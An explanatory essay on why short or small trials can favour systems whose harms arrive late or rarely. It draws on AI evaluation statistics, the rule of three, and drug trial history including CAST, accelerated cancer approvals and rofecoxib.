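# How short evaluation windows favor systems whose risks arrive late

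## Why a short trial can pick the worse of two systems

People often use a trial to choose between two drugs, versions of a web page, trading programs or AI models. They use both options for a while, add up the good and bad results of each, and keep the one with the better total. The total includes only results that occur during the trial. If an option's benefits come early and its harms come late, or its harms are so rare that none occur during the trial, its total will be too high, and it can win even if it is the worse option.

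The *evaluation window* is the period during which a trial counts a system's benefits and harms. *Exposure* is the number of uses, patients, miles or hours in which a harm could have occurred during that window. *Latency* is the time between the use that causes a harm and the moment someone can observe the harm. An *aggressive system* gets a higher immediate score by acting in ways that cause delayed or rare harm. A drug can be aggressive in this sense, and so can a lending rule that approves nearly everybody, because the word doesn't imply intent.

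A trial's length (its window) and the number of uses it covers (its exposure) usually increase together, but they can vary separately. An internet company can test a new feature on a million people in an afternoon, which gives it a lot of exposure in a short window. A surgeon who follows forty patients for ten years has a long window but little exposure. A trial can miss rare harms because it has too little exposure, or slow harms because it ends before they appear. These problems have different remedies, as a small example shows.

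### A thousand tasks

System A nets 1.00 on every task. System B nets 1.10 per task, but each task has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a loss of 4,000. The losses average 4,000/20,000 = 0.20 per task, so B is worth 0.90 per task and A is the better system.

If each system runs for 1,000 tasks, the chance that B gets through without a loss is (1 − 1/20,000)^1,000, or about 95%. In all of those trials B wins by 1,100 to 1,000, even though the scores are added up correctly. B's average over a great many such trials would also be correct, at 0.90 per task, but almost no single trial comes near that figure. About nineteen in twenty give 1.10, and nearly all the rest give −2.90.

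The −2.90 is also an error, but in the opposite direction. One early loss makes B look far worse than A when it is only a tenth worse. The evaluator still picks the right system, but only by luck. If the loss occurred only once in 100,000 tasks, B would be worth 1.06, more than A, but one trial in a hundred would still include a loss and lead the evaluator to go back to A with great confidence.

Running more tasks helps, though more slowly than one might think.

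| Tasks per system | Average number of losses | Chance of at least one loss | Losses B can have and still win | Chance that B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 5% | 0 | 95% |
| 20,000 | 1 | 63% | 0 | 37% |
| 60,000 | 3 | 95% | 1 | 20% |
| 100,000 | 5 | 99% | 2 | 12% |
| 250,000 | 12.5 | over 99.9% | 6 | 3% |

At 60,000 tasks the harm will almost certainly have shown itself, and B still wins one trial in five. Over that many tasks B builds up a lead of 6,000, and one loss takes away only 4,000. It takes two to put B behind. So a trial long enough to reveal a harm can still be too short to rank the systems. Nor is the improvement smooth. At 39,000 tasks a single loss is just enough to sink B, which then wins 14% of the time; at 41,000 the lead just covers one loss, and B wins 39% of the time. (That jump comes from giving every loss the same size. Real losses vary, which would blur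 it.)

The example is also mild. If the loss were a hundred times larger and a hundred times rarer (400,000 once in two million tasks), B would still be worth 0.90, but a trial of 60,000 tasks would finish without a loss 97% of the time.

This problem affects AI models because they handle far more queries in use than in testing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives the example of a kind of prompt so rare that a million test prompts would probably contain none, while ten billion prompts in use would contain about a hundred. The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of queries. According to *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated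 Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), this number can differ by a factor of ten or more between models with comparable benchmark scores.

Testers can partly get around the rarity of a harm without running billions of tests. Jones and colleagues estimated how probable a harmful answer was for each query, rather than recording whether the model gave one, and extrapolated from the riskiest queries in the test to the riskiest ones in a larger deployment. When they used only 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. However, this method depends on the harm leaving some measurable trace at the moment of use.

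### When the loss arrives on day 90

If System B is otherwise unchanged but its loss appears 90 days after the task that caused it, no loss will appear during the 30-day trial, however many tasks the evaluator runs in parallel.

Suppose the evaluator runs the trial with ten million users. B will have set in motion about 500 losses, worth two million in total, but none will have appeared by day 30. B will be ahead by a million at that point and behind by a million once the losses come in. Adding users doesn't fix this, as it would if the losses were merely rare. If anything, it makes matters worse, because a huge sample puts a very narrow margin of error around the wrong number. With a 90-day delay, B's measured score is too high by 0.20 every time, whereas when the loss was merely rare, the score varied widely but was right on average.

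A window somewhat longer than the latency helps less than its length suggests. A trial of 120 days at 500 tasks a day again covers 60,000 tasks, but only the 15,000 from the first 30 days are old enough for their losses to have appeared, while the benefits of all 60,000 are already in the total. B wins 83% of such trials, compared with 20% when losses were immediate. The evaluator could instead count benefits and losses only from tasks at least 90 days old. This removes the advantage B gets from having its benefits counted before its losses, but it leaves only 15,000 tasks of evidence, on which B still wins 47% of the time. An evaluation therefore has to run long enough to collect the exposure, and then continue until the late harms from the last tasks have had time to appear.

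Waiting for the outcome that matters costs money, so evaluators often use a surrogate endpoint, an early measure that stands in for that outcome, such as tumor shrinkage in place of survival. A short trial can also overstate benefits as well as miss harms, since some features do well in their first weeks only because they are new. Experimenters call this a novelty effect.

With a recent method from OpenAI, a developer can test a model on many conversations before release and still learn little about harms that arrive late. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with an older model, had an unreleased model write the next reply in each, and counted how often that reply misbehaved. This improves on made-up test prompts because the conversations are real. But graders judged only the one new reply, so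 the method can't measure a harm that builds up over weeks of conversation, however large the sample. Williams and colleagues also tried simulating several turns and saw no meaningful improvement in their estimates. That is some reassurance about the misbehaviors they tracked, all of which a grader could label from a single reply, but not much about slow harms.

### Choosing the best of many

Most real trials compare more than two systems. Suppose the evaluator tests A against ten variants of B, again with immediate losses, gives each system 1,000 tasks, and keeps the one that scores highest. A now wins only if all ten variants have a loss. If the losses occur independently, the chance of that is less than one in ten trillion. A longer trial helps A less against ten variants than against one. At 60,000 tasks per system, a single B beats A in 20% of trials, while the best of ten beats it in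 89%. If the variants differ, and the riskier ones earn more per task, a trial too short to show the losses ranks them by immediate gain alone and puts the riskiest first.

This is a severe case of a general effect that Smith and Winkler (2006) described for decision analysis in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, quoted in EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all truly worth zero, and each has an unbiased estimate with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates is on average 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that much. Picking the highest estimate creates this bias even though each estimate is unbiased on its own.

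AI developers often choose whichever option scores highest. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied language models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small test. After the first round, most rewrites made performance worse. With a 16-item test, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on a separate set of 600 items. With a 256-item test, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

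Public rankings can also reward luck. On Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users vote between two anonymous answers, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 variants that Meta tested privately before releasing its Llama 4 models. The researchers also entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but the result is hard to dispute because only luck separated the two scores. A developer free to publish the higher one would have gained four places.

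The usual remedy is to score the winner again on fresh items, and Hu and Tang found that this removes the average bias. It works much less well on System B, because a second trial of 1,000 tasks has the same 95% chance of finishing without a loss as the first did. If the loss takes 90 days to appear, a second 30-day trial will also end before it appears.

### What a clean record is worth

An evaluator who has seen no harm in n uses can still say something about how common the harm might be. Let p be the chance of harm in one use. If the uses are independent, the chance of n clean ones in a row is (1 − p)^n. Now look for the highest p that would still leave a 5% chance of such a run:

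(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n.

If n independent uses produce no harm, the harm rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which is known as the *rule of three*. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

By the rule of three, 1,000 tasks without a loss put System B's loss rate below about 1 in 333. At that rate, losses of 4,000 would subtract an average of 12 per task, and B would be worth −10.90. The trial that B won by 1.10 to 1.00 was therefore compatible with any value for B between −10.90 and 1.10. B is better than A only if its loss rate is under 1 in 40,000, and by the same rule an evaluator would need 120,000 tasks in a row without a loss to establish that.

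Doctors have used the rule for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons for samples of more than 30. Many surgeons were then reporting no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of keyhole operations. Drug regulators' guidance also calls for the rule when a trial has not found a particular side effect, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

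Critics of the rule object mainly to how people use its result. The figure 3/n is a pessimistic limit, not an estimate, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that comparisons between treatments become incoherent when decision makers mix the two. If a new drug has no deaths among 300 patients and an old one has 100 deaths among 100,000, the limit for the new drug is 1% and the measured rate for the old one is 0.1%. The new drug then looks ten times as deadly only because so few patients have taken it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using whatever else one knows about the risk, because it is "better to be candid than conservative." That seems right for System B, since an evaluator learns more from knowing that B earns its extra 0.10 by skipping a safety check than from 1,000 clean tasks.

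A trial of 1,000 clean tasks is weak evidence that B is harmless. If the evaluator began with even odds on whether B was harmless or had its true loss rate of 1 in 20,000, the clean trial lowers the probability of the harmful version only from 50% to 49%. Kaur (2026) does a similar calculation for AI safety tests in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper from a security company's research lab. With 520 prompts and a harm rate of about 1 in 1,000, one observed failure provides 1.7 times as much evidence as a clean result. At 1 in 100,000, it provides about 266 times as much. For common harms, a clean result provides more evidence than a failure, and 299 clean prompts are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1% at the usual 95% confidence.

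All of this rests on assumptions that a real trial may not meet. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to drug research, advises readers who see a report of zero harms to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. Of these three, the formula includes only the number of patients.

The uses have to be independent. A thousand tasks from ten customers may behave more like ten trials than a thousand. Repeated attempts at one task have the same problem, and *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that one of the zeros AI developers published was based on them. It also found a reported 0% with no denominator, from which nobody can calculate a limit.

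A limit estimated from a trial also holds only if conditions stay the same. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehavior varied more within the life of one model than between that model and the next, although updates to the model's standing instructions explain an unknown part of this. New applications, world events and even the season change what people ask, so a limit estimated from March's conversations applies only to similar conversations.

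Someone also has to recognize the harm when it happens, and this requirement can make the limit much less precise. With the roughly 700,000 items that Williams and colleagues sampled, the rule of three would give a limit of about 1 in 233,000 for any one unseen misbehavior. They set their own detection threshold at about 1 in 35,000 because they assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new kind of misbehavior only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for as many as ten new kinds. A late harm fails this requirement completely, because there is nothing yet to recognize on the day of use.

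The rule also covers only one harm at a time, and testers do not start with a list of possible harms. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely the next session is to bring a type of failure not yet seen. They drew sessions at random from about 5,000 real sessions of AI agents writing software, with the failures sorted into 538 types. The chance was around 15% at the start and still just under 10% after some 3,000 sessions. Developers can use their method to tell when that chance has dropped below a chosen level, but it does not account for how much harm the unseen failures would do. Li and colleagues say that no amount of sampling can fix this if the harm has no upper limit, because an event too unlikely for any test to detect could still outweigh everything else. System B's risk was easy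 to calculate only because its loss was fixed at 4,000.

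## Heart-rhythm drugs and cancer drugs approved on early measures

The trial of System B at least counted the gains and losses that the evaluator cared about. Many drug trials count only a surrogate endpoint, such as cholesterol in place of heart attacks. (Web companies do much the same when they use a week of clicks to predict a year of revenue.)

A surrogate makes a trial shorter, but it can introduce an error that enrolling more patients won't remove. Most drugs have more than one effect, so a drug that improves the surrogate may also harm patients in a way the surrogate doesn't measure.

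### How a drug can improve the measure and harm the patient

Suppose that heart patients with frequent extra heartbeats die more often than patients with few. A new drug suppresses the extra beats, but it also has an unrelated effect on the heart that adds seven percentage points to everybody's risk of death. A trial with 1,000 patients in each group might come out like this:

| | No drug | Drug |
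|---|---|---|
| Patients with frequent extra beats | 800, of whom 64 die (8%) | 200, of whom 30 die (15%) |
| Patients with few extra beats | 200, of whom 6 die (3%) | 800, of whom 80 die (10%) |
| Total deaths | 70 | 110 |

The drug succeeds at reducing extra heartbeats, raising the number of patients who have few of them from 200 to 800 out of 1,000. If extra beats accounted for the whole difference in risk, deaths would fall from 70 to 40, but they rise to 110. With or without the drug, patients with few extra beats still die less often than the others. A researcher could confirm that correlation in a hundred thousand patients without learning that the drug itself adds seven percentage points to the risk of death.

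In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter test. Once you know a patient's result on the surrogate, learning whether the patient took the drug should tell you nothing more about the outcome. In symbols,

P(death | extra beats, drug) = P(death | extra beats).

The drug in the table fails because a patient with few extra beats has a 10% risk of death with it and 3% without it. A drug would also fail if extra beats were only a sign of a scarred heart. Suppressing the beats would leave the scar, so treated patients with few extra beats would die more often than patients who have few without treatment.

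In *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, a review for a US institute that assesses the value of drugs, Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026) write that published criteria for surrogates vary, but all require the treatment's effect on the outcome to pass through the surrogate. They cite LDL cholesterol as a measure with good evidence behind it, and the distance a patient can walk in six minutes as one without good evidence.

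Prentice's test is hard to use because it requires data on the outcome itself from people with and without the drug. Collecting that data takes the kind of long trial that researchers use surrogates to avoid. Even if a surrogate passes for one drug, the next drug may have a side effect that the surrogate doesn't capture.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Real heart drugs followed a pattern much like the one in the table. After a heart attack, many people have extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and people with many of these beats are more likely to die suddenly. Encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, so it seemed that the drugs would also prevent sudden deaths. In the late 1980s, researchers began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to test whether they did.

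According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, the American College of Cardiology's summary of the study, patients qualified if they had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. The investigators excluded anyone whose arrhythmia caused fainting. The participants had mild symptoms or none, so the main benefit they could get from the drugs was a longer life.

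Before randomization, the investigators openly gave each patient a drug to see whether it suppressed the extra beats. Only patients whose extra beats were suppressed entered the randomized comparison, in which about half took a drug and half took a placebo, without knowing which they were taking. Wyse, Hallstrom and colleagues (1991), in *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial (CAST)*, studied 318 people who survived the open phase but never entered the comparison. In about 70% of them, the drugs had failed to suppress the extra beats, caused adverse events, or both. These 318 people had worse hearts than the patients on placebo, and 8.5% of them died or needed resuscitation from cardiac arrest, compared with 4% of the patients on placebo.

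The open phase should have made the drugs look better. It removed many patients who reacted badly right away, and any deaths during it were not counted in the comparison. Every patient who remained had already shown the improvement doctors hoped for.

Patients on the drugs still died at a higher rate than those on placebo. NEJM Journal Watch reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 people treated. Deaths from arrhythmia, which doctors wanted to prevent, numbered 43 on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

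Fainting, heart failure, further heart attacks and nonfatal episodes of dangerous rhythm were about equally common in the two groups, so a trial that counted these events instead of deaths would have missed the harm. The investigators also could not explain how the drugs caused the extra deaths, which makes it harder to trust reasoning about mechanisms as a way to choose safe surrogates.

### Was the harm late?

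The evidence that the drugs' harm was delayed is weak, even though early studies had favored the drugs and CAST, a ten-month trial, found them harmful.

After stopping encainide and flecainide, the investigators continued testing another drug, moricizine, in a trial called CAST-II. They enrolled people sooner after their heart attacks and with weaker hearts, and allowed a higher dose. They also compared moricizine with a placebo from the first doses, whereas everyone in the original trial had started on a drug. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that they ended CAST-II early because too many patients died of heart problems in their first two weeks on moricizine, and a long-term benefit now seemed unlikely.

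A two-week trial could therefore have detected moricizine's danger, provided it was large enough and counted deaths. The result doesn't establish when encainide and flecainide began to kill people, because moricizine is a different drug and the CAST-II patients were sicker. But it suggests that the first trial's design may have hidden early harm, because nobody could compare deaths on and off the drugs during a phase when every patient was taking one.

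A trial also needs enough patients to detect a difference in deaths. According to the American College of Cardiology, 90% of patients on encainide or flecainide were alive at one year, compared with 95% on placebo. With 100 patients per group, that would mean about ten deaths against five, and a gap at least that wide would appear by chance about one time in five even if the two treatments were equally safe. Running the earlier studies for longer would not have helped much, because they were small and counted heartbeats rather than deaths.

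If the risk was steady over the ten months, the investigators could have seen the same 63 deaths by following 7,550 patients for one month. Total patient-time mattered more than the length of the trial, and counting deaths mattered most.

### Cancer drugs approved before the survival results

Many cancer drugs have also been approved on surrogates. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to grant *accelerated approval* to a drug for a serious disease if the drug's effect on a surrogate is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. For cancer drugs, the surrogate is usually the response rate (the share of patients whose tumors shrink by a set amount) or progression-free survival (the time a patient lives without the cancer getting worse).

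Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, examined the 129 accelerated approvals that the FDA granted for cancer from 2013 to 2023, counting each use of a drug separately. For 46 of these, more than five years had passed since approval. Only 20 of the 46, or 43%, had shown longer survival or better quality of life in a confirmatory trial. The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, at least nine of them without either benefit having been shown. Ten approvals had been withdrawn, and seven still had trials running after a median of 6.3 years.

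Drugs can pass confirmatory trials without showing that patients live longer or better, because these trials often use surrogates too. Of the 48 conversions to regular approval in the whole sample, 19 rested on overall survival, 21 on progression-free survival and seven on response rates, while one was granted despite a negative trial. In *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), an article from the American Association for Cancer Research, Cliff argues for measuring survival in cancers that kill quickly and collecting good data on quality of life in slower ones, where later treatments obscure any difference in survival.

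In a newer study of survival alone, *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) followed 90 approvals from 2012 to 2020. They found a survival benefit for 27, none for 30, and no answer yet for 33, so a little under half of the 57 with an answer helped patients live longer. This sample overlaps a good deal with the earlier one, so the result does not independently confirm the 43%. Some of the 30 with no measured benefit may also be for drugs that work. Kaltenboeck and colleagues point out that patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug once their cancer grows, which shrinks the measured difference in survival.

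Avastin resembles the heart drugs more closely. The FDA gave it accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because it seemed to delay the cancer's progression. Later trials found no survival benefit, and the FDA revoked the approval in 2011. Kaltenboeck and colleagues attribute the result partly to deaths from the treatment. They also link shorter survival to the industry's habit of testing cancer drugs at the highest dose patients can tolerate. A drug at that dose can be an aggressive system in the sense used here, since it may shrink more tumors in the first months while doing damage that can be fully measured only in a survival trial.

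With cancer drugs, though, the harms often appear before the benefits. Kaltenboeck and colleagues note that evidence of side effects tends to build up faster than evidence that a drug works, especially if the benefit is modest. The error in a short trial is therefore mostly in the estimated benefit, because researchers treat tumor shrinkage as if it were longer survival.

A recent example is Zepzelca, a small cell lung cancer drug to which the FDA gave accelerated approval in June 2020 because it shrank tumors. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) describes the randomized trial that followed, with 724 patients. Median survival was 8.7 months on Zepzelca alone and 10.7 months on standard chemotherapy. Without a reported test of whether chance could explain the gap, we shouldn't conclude that Zepzelca shortened lives, and it caused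 serious side effects in fewer patients (35% against 64%). But patients on it didn't live longer, and the FDA withdrew the approval on September 30, 2026, more than six years after granting it. Most of that delay can't have come from waiting for the drug to show its effect in individual patients, since half of them died within a year.

Time may have mattered even less for another combination, adagrasib with cetuximab for a type of colorectal cancer. OncLive's *FDA Withdraws Indication for Adagrasib Plus Cetuximab in Previously Treated, KRAS G12C–Mutated* (2026) reports that the combination lost its approval for that use after a trial in which it did not beat chemotherapy on either survival or progression-free survival. Progression is an early measure, so a randomized comparison might have exposed the problem without a long wait.

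Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025) cites work by Catherine Hwang and colleagues on four cancer approvals that were later withdrawn. The time from approval to the first public report of a negative confirmatory trial varied from 12 to 113 months.

### What patients gain from early approval

Accelerated approval began as a response to the AIDS crisis, when people were dying while trials ran. Kaltenboeck and colleagues credit it with early access to HIV drugs and to imatinib, which transformed the treatment of one form of leukemia. Keytruda's manufacturer estimates that accelerated approval brought the drug, an immune therapy that greatly improved ten-year survival in advanced melanoma, to patients about three years sooner. Patients who would have died during those three years could not have benefited from waiting for more certain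 evidence.

Naci and colleagues estimated that early access gave people on Medicare, the US health insurance program for people aged 65 and over, a total of 76,164 extra years of life between 2012 and 2022. Three of the 90 approvals accounted for 68% of that total. Forty-one produced no gain, and four produced an estimated loss.

This is the reverse of System B, because a few very large gains make up for many approvals that achieve little. A regulator who judged the program on a handful of approvals could easily miss all three of the big successes and conclude that the program was worthless. The estimate is rough, since the researchers fitted simple curves to trial results and assumed no gain where survival data were missing. Life years also don't measure how patients felt. Medicare spent about $20 billion extra, a third of it on drugs with a proven survival benefit.

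*Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared patients in ordinary care and found better outcomes with most of the accelerated-approval drugs it studied than with existing treatments. Most of the researchers work for Genentech, which sells cancer drugs. A larger problem is that doctors choose who gets a new drug, so the difference in outcomes may partly reflect those choices.

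Some surrogate markers, such as LDL cholesterol, are well supported by evidence, but many have less support. Precision Medicine Online describes a 2024 study in which Joseph Ross of Yale and colleagues checked 37 markers that the FDA accepts outside cancer. Most lacked strong evidence from published meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials.

The FDA's cancer center regards drugs whose benefit is never confirmed as "an expected tradeoff" for speed. This is reasonable as long as someone identifies those drugs fairly soon.

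### Starting the confirmatory trial before approval

For years, companies were slow to confirm whether drugs approved on early measures helped patients. HCPLive reports that 54 of 100 confirmatory trials that companies had completed or owed by September 2021 were late. Approval makes these trials harder to run, because patients who can get a drug from their doctor have less reason to join a study that may assign them something else.

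Starting the confirmatory trial early seems to speed conversion to regular approval. According to FDA figures in the trade publication Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway*, cancer drugs took an average of three years to convert if the trial was already running at the time of accelerated approval, and 4.9 years if it began later. The early start may not explain all of that difference. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, a study of 102 converted approvals, found that drugs with a high benefit tended to have that benefit confirmed soonest, and companies may be quicker to begin trials they expect to succeed.

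In late 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to require, "as appropriate", that a confirmatory trial be under way before accelerated approval. The FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), a guidance document that was still a draft in May 2026, says the agency generally intends to use this power. The FDA would count a trial as under way if it had begun enrolling patients, had a sensible completion date, and was progressing well enough to meet it. The agency may make exceptions, for instance for some rare diseases. The guidance also gives a safety reason for completing confirmatory trials quickly, which is that accelerated approvals usually rest on smaller or shorter trials that may reveal less about rare or delayed side effects. Regular approval can miss such effects too, as it did with the painkiller rofecoxib.

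The agency has still acted on the law. Richard Pazdur, who led its cancer center, told companies that it would turn down even a drug shown to be safe and effective if its confirmatory trial was not under way, according to Pink Sheet. In March 2024 the agency rejected two applications for Regeneron's blood cancer drug odronextamab over lack of progress on confirmatory trials, as Fierce Pharma's *'Most' cancer meds approved under FDA's accelerated pathway couldn't prove survival benefit* reports. The law also sped up contested withdrawals. The process took seven months for the myeloma drug Pepaxto under the new procedure, compared with 30 months under the old one for Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, according to Kaltenboeck and colleagues.

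The law's wider effect is harder to judge. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count six cancer approvals that the FDA withdrew between 1999 and 2021 and 25 after that, but the agency had begun reviewing doubtful approvals before the law passed. Time to withdrawal had also been falling for years. The trend in time to regular approval depends on the period studied. One analysis that Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite shows a drop from 4.3 years in 1992–2013 to 2.3 years in 2014–2024, while Liu and colleagues found a rise from 1.6 to 3.6 years among approvals from 2013 to 2017. Liu and colleagues used a five-year mark, which approvals granted under the new law will not start to reach until the end of 2027.

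Companies can also avoid the requirement for confirmatory trials by getting regular approval based on a surrogate from the start. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes a study of 385 cancer drug approvals from 2006 to 2025. The share based mainly on response rates rose from 10% in the first five years to 42.6% in the last five, while the share based on overall survival fell from 40% to 18.7%. In recent years, most approvals based on surrogates were regular approvals. The 2022 law does not require confirmatory trials for those drugs, so doctors may never learn whether the drugs help patients live longer.

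## Rofecoxib: when did the heart attacks begin?

The largest trial of rofecoxib, a painkiller Merck sold as Vioxx, used no surrogate endpoint. It counted bleeding ulcers, which patients wanted to avoid, and heart attacks. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004 because of an excess of heart attacks and strokes. By then more than 80 million people had taken it, according to *Failing the Public Health* (2004), a commentary in the New England Journal of Medicine. Merck later argued in court that the danger began only after 18 months of use, but the evidence for this turned out to be weak. A delay that long would make rofecoxib a clear case of a late harm that short trials could not have caught.

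Older painkillers such as naproxen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. COX-1 helps protect the stomach lining and helps blood platelets clump, while COX-2 drives inflammation and pain. Rofecoxib blocks mainly COX-2, so it should relieve pain with fewer ulcers. But COX-2 is also the body's chief source of prostacyclin, which keeps platelets from clumping. A drug that reduces prostacyclin without blocking COX-1 could plausibly cause clots.

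### The VIGOR trial

*Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen*, by Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, reported in November 2000 on a trial called VIGOR. The researchers randomly assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to rofecoxib or naproxen and followed them for a median of nine months. The rofecoxib dose was twice the highest dose the FDA had approved for long-term use.

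Rofecoxib led to fewer serious stomach problems than naproxen, as its makers had hoped. These problems, mostly ulcers and bleeding, affected 56 patients on rofecoxib and 121 on naproxen. The worst of them (perforations, obstructions and severe bleeding) affected 16 and 37 patients, respectively. The two drugs relieved arthritis about equally well.

The paper gave heart attacks only as percentages, 0.4% on rofecoxib and 0.1% on naproxen, and described the difference as a reduction with naproxen. Naproxen could plausibly have this effect, because it also blocks COX-1 and so makes platelets less likely to clump. Bombardier and colleagues had expected something similar. They had set up independent committees to review heart and clotting events, but planned to analyze those events later, together with other trials.

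Drazen (2005) pointed out in an editorial that VIGOR had no placebo group, so nobody could tell whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks, naproxen prevented them, or chance produced the gap. A longer trial of the same two drugs could have ruled out chance, but it could not have distinguished between the other two explanations. Still, for rofecoxib to be harmless, naproxen would have had to prevent about three quarters of heart attacks, a surprisingly large effect for a painkiller.

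### Two cut-off dates

The percentages in the paper came from 17 heart attacks among patients on rofecoxib and four among those on naproxen. Three more patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks before the trial ended, but the paper left them out. *Expression of Concern*, by the journal's editors (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), gives the counts with and without these three patients.

| | Patient-years on rofecoxib | Heart attacks, rofecoxib | Heart attacks, naproxen | Relative risk (95% interval) |
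|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 2,315 | 17 | 4 | 4.25 (1.39 to 17.37) |
| With the omitted three | 2,698 | 20 | 4 | 5.00 (1.68 to 20.13) |

The smaller count stopped at February 10, 2000, before the cut-off for stomach events. The paper's 56 stomach events on rofecoxib, at a rate of 2.1 per 100 patient-years, imply about 2,670 patient-years of exposure, so the heart data covered roughly 14% less exposure than the stomach data.

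A drug looks better than it is when a trial stops counting harms before it stops counting benefits. Rofecoxib patients had 21 fewer of the worst stomach events, but they had 13 more heart attacks by the published count and 16 more by the full count. The size of the error depends on when the harm occurs. Suppose a trial counts benefits for twelve months and harms for ten. If the harm occurs at a steady rate, the trial counts ten twelfths of it, and dividing by the months of exposure corrects the error completely. If the harm begins only after month nine, the trial counts one month of it out of three, and dividing by exposure still gives less than half the true rate for the year.

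In VIGOR, the heart attack rate on rofecoxib looks steady. At the published rate, the missing 383 patient-years would have included about 2.8 heart attacks, and they included three. The omission therefore understated the risk but did not hide a late surge. The risk was still detectable in the published data, because 17 heart attacks on rofecoxib against four on naproxen was unlikely to be chance.

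The omission mattered more for the paper's reassuring report of no significant difference in heart attacks among most patients. That group excluded the roughly 4% whose heart histories called for aspirin but who were not taking any. Adding the omitted cases changed the larger group's count from nine against four to 12 against four. Curfman and colleagues called the distinction between the two groups misleading. The new figures don't quite establish a difference in the larger group, because the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk still runs from 0.91 to 12.78.

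The editors had assumed that the three cases came in too late for publication. A Merck memorandum disclosed in litigation showed that at least two authors knew of them in July 2000, more than four months before the paper appeared. The editors also found that someone had deleted other heart data from the manuscript two days before submission.

Merck replied that the three heart attacks happened after a cut-off date set in advance and did not materially change the conclusions. According to MM+M, a trade publication, the company also said it had given the data to the FDA in 2000. Thomas Schnitzer, one of the trial's authors, said in Pharm Exec's *Thought Leader Scientific Expression* that the independent safety board had chosen the separate cut-off date for heart data. Setting a date in advance protects against picking a convenient one afterwards, but it doesn't explain why the authors left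 the paper unrevised once they knew of the later cases, or why benefits and harms needed different dates.

*Reporting bias in medical research* describes a related problem with how researchers reported the benefits of celecoxib, a rival drug of the same type. They published six months of data showing fewer ulcers when they already had twelve months of data showing no advantage.

### APPROVe and the 18 months

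Merck withdrew rofecoxib because of APPROVe, a trial of whether the drug could prevent bowel polyps. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005) reported the trial's cardiovascular results in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*. They assigned 1,287 patients to 25 mg of rofecoxib a day and 1,299 to a placebo, for a planned three years. Because the control group took a placebo, a protective effect of naproxen could not explain a difference between the groups. The investigators stopped the trial about two months early, after 46 patients on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo had a confirmed heart attack, stroke or other clotting event.

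When Bresalier and colleagues split the trial in half, nearly all the difference was in the second half.

| | Events on rofecoxib (per 100 patient-years) | Events on placebo (per 100 patient-years) | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 0–18 | 22 (1.33) | 20 (1.13) | 1.18 (0.64 to 2.15) |
| Months 19–36 | 24 (1.71) | 6 (0.38) | 4.45 (1.77 to 13.32) |
| Whole trial | 46 (1.50) | 26 (0.78) | 1.92 (1.19 to 3.11) |

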